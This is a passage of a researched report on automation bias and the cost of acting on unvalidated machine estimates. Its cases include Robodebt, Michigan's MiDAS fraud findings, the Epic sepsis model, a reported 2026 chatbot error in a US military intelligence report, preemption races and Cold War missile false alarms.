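| No timer, no AI | 0.58 | 63 | 0.55 |
| No timer, advice at once | 0.74 | 48 | 0.93 |
| No timer, advice afterwards | 0.75 | 65 | 0.69 |
| Timer, no AI | 0.59 | 41 | 0.86 |
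| Timer, advice at once | 0.72 | 39 | 1.11 |
| Timer, advice afterwards | 0.75 | 56 | 0.80 |

With the timer on, people who got the advice after giving their own answer scored slightly less per minute than people without any AI. They were more accurate on each puzzle but solved fewer of them. They were also three points more accurate than people who saw the advice at once, but that difference is within the margin of error. If it is real, delaying the advice is worthwhile only when an error does nearly twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. Errors may be that harmful in an emergency ward, but not in a game that scores only correct answers.

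People who had worked with a timer kept working faster after it was removed, which made it harder to compare timed and untimed work. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked either with timers throughout or without them. When the advice appeared at once, people under time pressure followed wrong or second-best advice significantly more often than people without it. They were also faster than those who got the advice afterwards, with similar accuracy. People who often followed bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, so an organisation could identify them early.

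Other results on time pressure seem to conflict. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced their pathologists more when there was a time limit. Under the limit, wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often, but when it did, the final estimates were further from the truth. However, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people accepted an AI's advice more often when they had more time.

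The difference may depend on whether people saw the machine's estimate before making their own. The pathologists saw the AI's figure as soon as they saw the image, so a time limit left them less time to reach a different one. In the experiment with the opposite result, people had already made an initial decision, and the time limit gave them less chance to revise it in response to the advice. In both cases, people in a hurry stayed close to the first answer they had. If this is right, the order of the answers matters more under a deadline. It doesn't explain everything, since Rosbach and colleagues also mention research in which people relied less on automation when time was critical.

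Extra time doesn't automatically help people tell good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer rejected more of the AI's wrong recommendations, but also more of its correct ones. The researchers did not assign the deliberation times, so people may have taken longer because they already doubted the advice. Participants who had more at stake also took longer, but they tended to follow wrong advice slightly more often.

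### Ignoring good advice

The opposite error, giving correct advice too little weight, can do just as much harm. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, ran three experiments in which 113 people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An automated aid gave its answer before each image, and participants knew it was right 93 percent of the time.

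On their own, they were right about 84 percent of the time, and with the aid about 90 percent. Simply repeating the aid's answer would have given them 93 percent. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, measures how well a source tells two possibilities apart by a number called d′. The best way to combine two independent sources gives

d′ combined = √(d′ person² + d′ aid²).

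Combining the person's d′ of about 2 with the aid's d′ of about 3 gives 3.6, which corresponds to 96 percent correct answers. The participants were less accurate than the aid, although they saw enough themselves to do better than it by combining the two sources.

Participants overruled the aid too readily. An aid that is right 93 percent of the time gives odds of 13 to 1 in favour of its answer, so a person should overrule it only when the evidence in the image against that answer is more than 13 times as strong as the evidence for it. For a person with a d′ of 2, the first impression would conflict with the aid's answer in about 21 percent of cases, but the evidence would be strong enough to justify overruling it in fewer than 4 percent. By following this rule, that person would correct 39 percent of the aid's errors, wrongly overrule 1 percent of its correct answers, and reach an accuracy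 of almost 95 percent.

In two of the experiments, the aid also rated the strength of its evidence. People did no better with these ratings than without them, though the ratings should have helped them decide when to overrule the aid. Earning points for correct answers and losing them for errors didn't bring people close to the ideal either, and neither did feedback after every answer.

Professional experience can make people more likely to neglect correct advice from an AI. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The researchers set the AI to be right 80 percent of the time. When people saw only its verdict, the tutors were right 70 percent of the time and the public 74 percent. The tutors went wrong on 21 percent of the cases that the AI had got right, and the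 public on 13 percent. Without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the public, so their confidence in overruling the AI exceeded their skill. The tutors' average age was 22, so they may not resemble senior professionals.

When the AI's verdicts came with written reasons, people accepted more of the correct verdicts but also more of the wrong ones. Both written reasons and highlighted passages made the task take well over 50% longer, without a significant gain in accuracy.

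The same experiment shows why counting how often people follow bad advice can exaggerate automation bias. On the cases that the AI got wrong, the tutors gave the same wrong answer 66 percent of the time after seeing its verdict and 52 percent of the time without seeing it. The advice therefore accounted for about 14 percentage points, and the difficulty of the cases accounted for the rest.

Most of this evidence comes from first encounters with a machine. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions and found that only 51 examined how behaviour changes with repeated use. They cite studies in which a machine's early mistakes led people to rely on it too little later. Swaroop and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both ensured that the AI's first few recommendations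 were right. The neglect that Chen's group observed therefore occurred even though the AI started well, and it could be greater where a new system makes mistakes early on.

### When review adds accuracy and when it only adds delay

Suppose that a machine is right in a share a of cases, and that an expert who reviews its answers corrects a share k of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers. The review changes accuracy by

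(1 − a)k − as,

which is positive only if k/s is greater than a/(1 − a). The expert must be four times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer if the machine is right 80 percent of the time, 13 times if it is right 93 percent of the time, and 99 times if it is right 99 percent of the time. The tutors corrected 34 percent of the AI's errors and spoiled 21 percent of its correct answers, a ratio of less than two. Their review lowered accuracy by ten points, and any time it took was a further loss.

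If some errors do more harm than others, each error counted in k and s should be weighted by the harm it does. A reviewer who catches a few disastrous errors can be worth having even if they also change many correct answers to wrong ones that do little harm.

Review works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt claims in which the debtor had not responded to the lawsuit. A case file had about 55 pages, and the students decided whether it met each of seven legal requirements. Half of the reviews used an AI that gave a recommendation for each requirement and quoted the supporting passages, with links to the pages.

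Students with the AI were right 5.3 percentage points more often than those without it, and took 26 percent less time. On the date of the last payment, for example, students alone were right 78 percent of the time, the AI alone 87 percent, and students with the AI 88 percent. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes. Students with the AI beat the AI alone by one to three points on six of the seven requirements and did two points worse on the other, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that their overall advantage over the AI alone was more than chance.

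A student's review takes about 37 seconds per requirement, which adds a little over four minutes to each case. If the small advantage over the AI alone is real, avoiding a wrongful judgment is well worth the extra time, because nothing urgent depends on the court's decision. The same gain would not justify delaying treatment for a bleeding patient by four minutes.

The students, unlike the tutors, had quoted passages that let them compare the AI's answer with the evidence instead of with their own impression. An expert can also add accuracy by using information the machine lacked, such as an earlier scan or a phone call to someone at the scene. An expert who sees only what the machine saw, is less accurate than the machine and has no quick way to check its answer will usually slow the decision without improving it. Such an expert can still improve on the machine by overruling it rarely, but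 the participants in these experiments seldom showed that restraint.

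## What harm has come from acting on estimates that were not validated?

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people based on averaged incomes. The method was unlawful, and nobody had measured how often it was wrong. Michigan used an unvalidated system to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. In 2026, a chatbot's error reportedly almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Sepsis detection, the only one of these four uses that clearly required an answer within hours, also went wrong when hospitals across the United States installed a warning system that missed two thirds of cases in an independent test.

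### Robodebt

Australia reduces welfare payments based on what recipients earn each fortnight. The tax office's records show only what each employer paid over a longer period, usually a year. The scheme known as Robodebt used a computer to compare these records with the income recipients had declared. If the tax record showed more, the Department of Human Services asked the recipient to explain the difference. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the software spread the income evenly over the period in the tax record and recalculated every payment. Anything they had been paid above the recalculated amount became a debt.

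This works for people with a steady income. In a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300. The table shows how averaging over a year affects three people.

| Earnings | Benefits received | Real debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 every fortnight | $250 every fortnight | 0 | 0 |
| $2,000 in 13 fortnights, nothing in 13 | $600 in the 13 without work | 0 | $4,550 |
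| $600 in 13 fortnights, nothing in 13 | $600 every fortnight, earnings undeclared | $1,950 | 0 |

The second person claimed only when out of work and was entitled to every dollar. Averaging gives them an income of $1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights, which cuts the benefit to $250 and creates a $350 debt each time. The third person was overpaid, but their average income is exactly $300, so the calculated debt is zero. Averaging is least accurate for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

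The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts to be based on averaging income in this way. The scheme went ahead, and the department never established how often averaging produced the wrong debt. Its officers had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers directly for payslips. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

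The government demanded $2,754 from Deanna Amato, a local government employee in Melbourne, and took her tax refund of about $1,700 as part payment. Her fortnightly pay records later showed that she had owed $1.48. She sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful.

By then people had been complaining for almost three years. Volunteers had collected their stories online, and members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals had cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove that the money was owed. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so each one helped only the person concerned and the department kept using the method.

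The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 people, according to Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021. It refunded the money, dropped its remaining demands and paid $112 million in compensation under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval. The Royal Commission calculated that the scheme, which was meant to save billions, had cost the budget about $565 million net. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

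The government refunded everyone because an average could not prove a debt. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but how many is still unknown.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS, which compared people's claims with their employers' records. If the two conflicted, the system sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, asking among other things whether they had intentionally given false information. Someone who did not answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud without an official looking at the case. Many of the people sent questionnaires had stopped claiming benefits months or years before and had no reason to log in.

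Some of the conflicts came from averaging, as in Australia. The federal appeals court's 2019 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* describes how the system could spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter and treat them as income in weeks when the person had not worked.

The penalty for fraud was up to four times the benefits in question, on top of repayment, so a person who had received $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The agency took the money from wages and tax refunds. Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the main state-court lawsuit, faced a demand for nearly $20,000 and lost his tax refunds before the agency accepted that he had done nothing wrong.

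Lawyers for claimants noticed the pattern, and a federal lawsuit in 2015 put pressure on the agency to stop making automatic findings and re-examine the old ones. The agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings in 2017. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the system had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an employee had taken some part. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong or unsupported, and the agency refunded roughly $21 million. In 2022, after Michigan's Supreme Court had ruled that the claimants could seek damages, the state agreed to settle for another $20 million.

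The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure exactly what they contributed. But their involvement was not much of a safeguard, since almost half of the accusations they handled still failed. The experiments on automation bias suggest one reason, which is that they started from cases the software had already marked as suspicious.

The review doesn't cover fraud that the system missed. It also gives little information about how well MiDAS could tell fraud from honest mistakes, because the rule on unanswered questionnaires did not distinguish between them. If a rule treats everyone who fails to reply as guilty, its predictive value is the rate of fraud among those people. Five automatic findings picked at random and checked by hand would have had more than a 99.99 percent chance of including at least one wrong accusation.

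### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, built a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

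Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 percent), and sepsis developed in only 843 of those (12 percent). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed.

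The model flagged 18 percent of patients and caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18 percent at random would have caught 18 percent of the cases, so the scores contained some information, but the doctors already had much of it. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so about one flag in 38 was useful.

The hospitals could have foreseen part of the problem from Epic's own figures. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an area under the curve of 0.80 and the same false alarm rate would catch about 59 percent of cases. Even if the model had performed as advertised, its predictive value at the Michigan base rate of just under 7 percent would have been 20 percent, meaning that four out of five alerts would have been false.

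Wong and colleagues measured errors rather than injuries, so their study doesn't show how many patients were harmed. The patients likely to have been harmed are those whom staff watched less closely because no alert had sounded, and those whose real alert came after a dozen false ones. Hospital staff also had to investigate the flags. The model's weakness became known only because a hospital had researchers who could test it independently, years after Epic began selling it.

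The 2021 figures describe the original model at one hospital. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) found that the model's accuracy differed considerably between hospitals and tended to be worse where sepsis was more common. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis had an area under the curve of 0.62. Scores from before doctors began treating the patient for a suspected infection were close to chance, which suggests that the model was partly detecting the doctors' suspicions.

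Epic released a second version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' records before using it, as Casey Ross reported in STAT that year. Local training addresses the differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a model with its own error rate. A hospital therefore cannot judge how its version performs from the 2021 result or from a good result elsewhere.

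### The cargo of a Chinese ship

The most recent of the four cases is also the least certain. CNN first reported it on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

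Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. All four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

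Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and cancelled the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the ship continued its voyage and the actual damage was a misuse of resources. That is a fair description of what happened, but only the officials' closer check spared people on both sides the harm a boarding would have caused.

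The size of the error is hard to judge because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The mistake would be more understandable if the cargo was industrial parts with some possible nuclear use than if it was furniture. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. There may have been checks that failed.

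Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command responded to CNN. Three senators have since asked inspectors general to investigate, which could confirm or correct the story. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators' letter relies on public reports and does not independently establish the failures it describes. The many articles about the ship don't confirm the story either, because they repeat CNN's account, including any mistakes its sources made.

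If the account is right, the second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that military decision-makers are used to treating a standard report as reliable. The format normally means that a trained person has weighed the evidence. Here the commanders received a fast estimate that looked like expert analysis, so they had no reason to give it the lower weight it deserved.

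### How a single error becomes a large harm

A careless official who misjudges one case in five harms a few people a week. The number of people that a faulty method harms is

cases per week × share of wrong decisions × weeks until someone stops it.

Automation increases the number of decisions made each week. With 20,000 letters a week and one in five wrong, 4,000 people a week have to defend themselves against a debt they don't owe, compared with 4,000 a year at the old pace. How long the errors continue still depends on courts, journalists and researchers, who work no faster than before. Robodebt ran for more than three years after its full launch before the government conceded in court, and MiDAS made automatic findings for almost two years.

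The same multiplication applies to military chatbots. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Nobody has published how often a false answer ends up in a circulated report. If one prompt in a million led to such a report, 20 million prompts would produce 20 of them. Israel National News reports that one of CNN's sources said errors of this type had happened elsewhere in the intelligence community.

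Rare and alarming findings need the strongest evidence but get the fastest response. Suppose that one cargo ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and that a chatbot flags every such cargo but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Only one alarm in eleven would then be real. These rates are invented, but nobody involved seems to have known the real ones.

In Australia and Michigan, the agencies also made the people affected disprove the estimates. Australians had to find payslips up to seven years old, some from employers that no longer existed. This harms the people least able to respond, such as those who are ill, have moved house or read English poorly. It also hides the error rate from the agency. If 60 percent of demands are wrong but only a third of the people who receive a wrong one can prove it, the agency cancels 20 percent of its demands and may believe that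 the other 80 percent are correct.

In early 2017 the Australian department defended its letters by saying that about a fifth of recipients had explained the discrepancy and owed nothing. It presented this as the process working as intended. The figure was only a minimum for the share of people who owed nothing, because it left out everyone who had paid or given up.

In the American intelligence case too, the burden of disproof moved. Once the claim about the ship was in a formal report, the officials who received it had to find the flaw, although the analyst had been much better placed to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* cites CNN's sources as saying that the technology puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and that younger analysts are more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny.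 An organisation that rewards analysts for producing more reports therefore leaves more of the checking to the reports' readers, who have less of the evidence.

A wrong first estimate can keep doing harm after a correction. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Early on, they read that paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a cupboard, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many who remembered the correction still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did so less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson. A commander who learns only that the ship's cargo was not nuclear has no other explanation to replace the first claim.

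Public accounts also keep repeating early figures after they have been revised. Many descriptions of MiDAS still give its error rate as 93 percent, which comes from an initial review of about 22,000 automatic findings. The completed review lowered the rate to 85 percent. TechRadar's headline about the ship used the phrase "nuclear arms on board", though the false report was about components. The summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes the misidentification as the analyst's mistake, while other accounts attribute it to the chatbot.

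### Would waiting have done more harm?

There is a serious case for acting early on uncertain estimates, because delay also causes harm. Critics who count the errors of a new system often forget those of the old one. The results of acting on an estimate should be compared with what would have happened without it. The earthquake calculations show that a warning that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be worth having for people who only need to get under a desk.

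For Robodebt, the comparison has to include overpayments that the department would never have pursued by hand. When it investigated about 20,000 cases a year, many people who had been overpaid kept the money at other taxpayers' expense. The computer match was a reasonable way to find cases worth examining. But some of the debts were already years old, and waiting another year for evidence would have cost only about $122 in interest per debt, at 3 percent on the average demand of about $4,070. Skipping the payslips let the department pursue more debts, but it had no need to act so quickly. If it had used the match only to choose cases for its officers to examine, in a series arrangement, it would have recovered less money on paper but probably more that it could legally keep.

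Michigan had a better reason to hurry. Someone who is claiming fraudulently costs the state up to $362 a week, the maximum benefit at the time, and the state may never recover the money. Stopping payments while an official investigates would be provisional, but it would have been harsh given the predictive value that the review later implied. Suspending 100 flagged people at the maximum rate would have saved about $5,400 a week from the 15 whose findings were upheld, and withheld about $30,800 from the other 85, who had no wages. The state could also have suspended payments quickly without immediately deciding whether the person intended fraud. The fourfold penalty could have waited for a hearing in every case, particularly where the person had already stopped claiming.

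The commanders who received the report about the ship could not know in advance that it was false. If the components had been real and the ship had reached port, the chance to seize them might have been lost. CNN did not say where the ship was going, so outsiders can't tell how much time there was. Officials see AI as a way to speed up decisions and keep pace with rivals, which can be a good reason to use it in combat. But a merchant ship covers only about 25 kilometres in an hour, and aircraft can follow it while someone rereads the manifest.

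Boarding a Chinese ship risks an armed clash between two nuclear powers. By the earlier formula for waiting, if an hour's delay would do a hundredth as much harm as the boarding, the check is worthwhile unless the commanders are already more than 99 percent sure. Sending up aircraft and preparing a boarding party in the meantime was defensible, because the commanders could call both back. But the check seems to have depended on someone deciding to look, which is less reassuring. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials, there is no single standard for verifying these systems' output.

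Speed matters most in sepsis. In *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) found that, among about 49,000 patients in New York State, each additional hour before staff completed the initial treatment was associated with 4 percent higher odds of death. The sickest patients may differ in other ways from those treated quickly, but few doctors would wait for certainty before starting treatment.

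Even with the poor figures from Michigan, the flags could still be useful. If checking a flagged patient takes ten minutes, 38 checks take a little over six hours. That is a modest amount of work to get antibiotics sooner to one patient whom doctors would otherwise have treated late. This reasoning no longer holds if staff stop responding to the flags, or if the checks take them away from other patients who are just as ill.

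Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department Setting*. At a hospital in Cleveland, they randomly assigned 598 emergency patients flagged by Epic's original model either to have the alert shown to doctors and pharmacists or to receive standard care without it. Patients whose alert was shown got antibiotics after 2.3 hours on average, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks, 24.1 compared with 22.5.

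The result comes from one emergency department, where patients arrive undiagnosed and a pharmacist was ready to act on the alert, so it may not apply to wards where doctors already suspect an infection. But the study does test the defence of acting early, because it compares patients whose doctors saw the estimate with patients whose doctors did not. The agencies in Australia and Michigan had no such comparison when they began to collect money.

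## What changes when a rival is also in a hurry?

A stopping rule for a single decision-maker balances the harm from an error against the harm from delay. A rival increases the harm from delay, because waiting gives the rival time to act first. The rival has the same problem, so both may hurry even though each would do better if neither did.

Suppose two players can each act fast and be right 70 percent of the time, or act slowly and be right 95 percent of the time. Whoever acts first gains 100 if right and loses 60 if wrong, and the other gets nothing. If both choose the same speed, a coin flip decides who goes first. On average, a fast player who goes first gains 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60 = 52, and a slow player who goes first gains 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 60 = 92. Two slow players each go first half the time, so they average 46. The table shows what one player gets on average, depending on the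 rival's choice.

| | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Error costs 60, act slowly | 46 | 0 |
| Error costs 60, act fast | 52 | 26 |
| Error costs 100, act slowly | 45 | 0 |
| Error costs 100, act fast | 40 | 20 |

When the penalty for an error is 60, acting fast is better whatever the rival does. Both players therefore hurry, and each ends up with 26 instead of the 46 they would get if both took their time. The action they take is also wrong 30 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, which may hurt people outside the game.

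When the penalty for an error is 100, a player with a patient rival gets 45 by waiting and only 40 by hurrying, so mutual patience is stable. The only change is the higher penalty, which hurts a fast player more because fast players make six times as many errors. Hurrying still raises the chance of going first from one half to one, but once the penalty exceeds about 82 in this game, a fast action is worth less than half as much as a slow one.

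Mutual haste is also stable, because a player with a fast rival gets 20 by hurrying and nothing by waiting. Acting fast stops being worthwhile altogether only when an error costs more than 233. Below that, the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. At an error cost of 100, waiting is better only if the rival is more than 80 percent likely to wait, so a moderate suspicion that the rival will hurry is enough to make a player hurry too. At an error cost of 150, that threshold falls to 40 percent.

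A more accurate machine can leave both players worse off. If the fast answer becomes right 75 percent of the time and an error still loses 100, acting before a rival who waits yields 50, up from 40 and now more than the 45 from waiting. Both players then hurry and get 25 each. They would not get back to 45 until the fast answer was as accurate as the slow one.

The outcome also depends on the payoff for coming second. If the second player received 12 instead of nothing, two patient players would get 52 each when the penalty for an error is 60, and neither would gain by acting early. If the second player lost 12, the players would not wait even with an error penalty of 100, because waiting would be worth only 39.

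### Researchers who fear being overtaken

Economists call such contests preemption games. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) studies two researchers who each privately have a breakthrough and decide how long to develop it before publishing. Waiting longer improves the work, but the other researcher may publish first and take the credit.

A simplified version shows how much the fear of being overtaken can lower quality. Suppose that the quality of the work after m years is Q = 1 − e^(−m), that a rival publishes first at a constant rate of h a year, and that coming second earns nothing. The researcher then maximises e^(−hm) × Q by publishing when Q′/Q = h, which is when the proportional improvement from a little more work equals the risk of being overtaken in that time. The quality at publication is 1/(1 + h). If h is 0.1, the researcher works for 2.4 years and reaches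 91 percent of the possible quality. If h is 0.5, the figures are 1.1 years and 67 percent. In a full model h isn't fixed, because the rival also publishes sooner for fear of being overtaken, which raises h further.

Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when researchers differ in ability, those who discover ideas faster also let them mature for longer. This is plausibly because a researcher with slower rivals risks less by waiting, and so can be more careful. Competition harms quality most when rivals are closely matched.

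Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked for this damage in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Nearly every solved structure goes into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held almost 150,000 of them by the end of the study period. The archive records when teams reached certain milestones, so Hill and Stein could identify cases where two teams were working on the same protein at once. It also calculates or checks measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, so scientists can't exaggerate the quality of their structures.

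Hill and Stein then estimated how important each protein looked before anyone solved it. They predicted how many citations its structure would receive from features a scientist would know at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about it. Compared with structures at the 10th percentile of this predicted importance, those at the 90th were 4 percentage points more likely to be part of a race, an increase of 60 percent. Teams finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

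These figures imply that even among the important structures, only about one in ten was part of a race. But a team can't tell whether it has a rival, so fear of a race can lower the quality of its work even when it has none.

Important proteins may be harder to solve, which would lower quality without any racing. Controlling for complexity hardly changed the results. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups tasked with solving a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of those from ordinary laboratories. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should fall with importance equally steeply in both, but it fell more steeply in the ordinary laboratories. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who were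 told at random that a project was very competitive also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. These answers agree with the findings on protein structures, though answers about a hypothetical project are weaker evidence than finished structures.

Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment for about $120,000 each time. This cost more than it would have for the first team to take longer. Hill and Stein estimate that recovering the lost quality has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion allowing for more uncertainty about the cost of an experiment.

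Scientists race to publish first even though coming second still brings fairly good rewards. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. Scientists may keep racing because their careers can depend on the journal.

### False alarms of a missile attack

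A later team can redo hurried scientific work, but no one can undo a missile launch, which makes missile warning the gravest case. During the Cold War, a missile from Soviet territory needed about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast needed much less. A country that expects to lose its own missiles in the attack has a reason to launch them on a warning alone. In the terms of the game, the loss from coming second is so large that a country may not wait, even though an error would be catastrophic. One difference favours patience, because neither country ever has to act.

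The three best-known false alarms began when machines indicated an attack in progress. Accounts of the American cases come from two official reports, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, and *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The account of the Soviet case comes mainly from later interviews with the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, and the recollections of his commander, Yuri Votintsev.

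| Date | What the machines reported | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack | Exercise data in the live warning system |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Missiles from submarines and from land, in changing numbers | A failed chip in a communications computer |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles, one after another | Sunlight that high clouds reflected towards a satellite |

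In November 1979, exercise data reached the live displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, because NORAD tested software on equipment connected to the warning system. Officers took about six minutes to contact the sites that ran the satellites and radars and learn that none had detected a missile. Meanwhile, fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

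A failing 46-cent chip caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD's computer continually sent messages to other command posts to show that the lines were working, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers made no sense, different command posts' displays showed different numbers, and the sensors again showed nothing. NORAD left the equipment unchanged to find the fault, and three days later the alarm came back.

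Officers had only minutes to work this out. In his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), the former CIA director Robert Gates describes how an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, during one of the false alarms of this period. The aide first reported an attack by more than 200 missiles, then revised the number to 2,200. According to Gates, the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when the aide called again to say the other warning systems showed no launches.

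Petrov had less evidence. The Soviet satellites reported one launch and then four more, and ground radar could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new satellite system. He also said he was far from certain, and knew he had been right only when the radars still showed nothing after the missiles should have come into view.

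In both American cases, the sensors had worked correctly and the fault was between them and the screens, so a telephone call to the sensor sites was enough to bypass it. In 1983 the satellites themselves were wrong, and asking their operators again would have brought the same answer. Only a different kind of sensor could check the warning, and radar needed more time than satellites.

Suppose that two warning systems use different kinds of sensors and their errors are independent. Each always detects an attack but also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. If the probability of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm from one system raises it to about 0.1 percent, and alarms from both raise it to 50 percent. In a crisis, when the probability might be one in a thousand before any alarm, one alarm raises it to 50 percent and two raise it to 99.9 percent. These rates are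 invented, but they show why a false alarm is most dangerous during a crisis, when officers have good reason to believe it.

The Soviet false alarm came at a very tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. The American alarms came in calmer conditions. Hart and Goldwater also counted 147 conferences in 18 months, about two a week, at which officers had to evaluate a possible missile threat. This practice teaches officers to expect a false alarm, which helps unless the attack is real.

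### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

When the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also helped planners decide which unit should strike a target and how.

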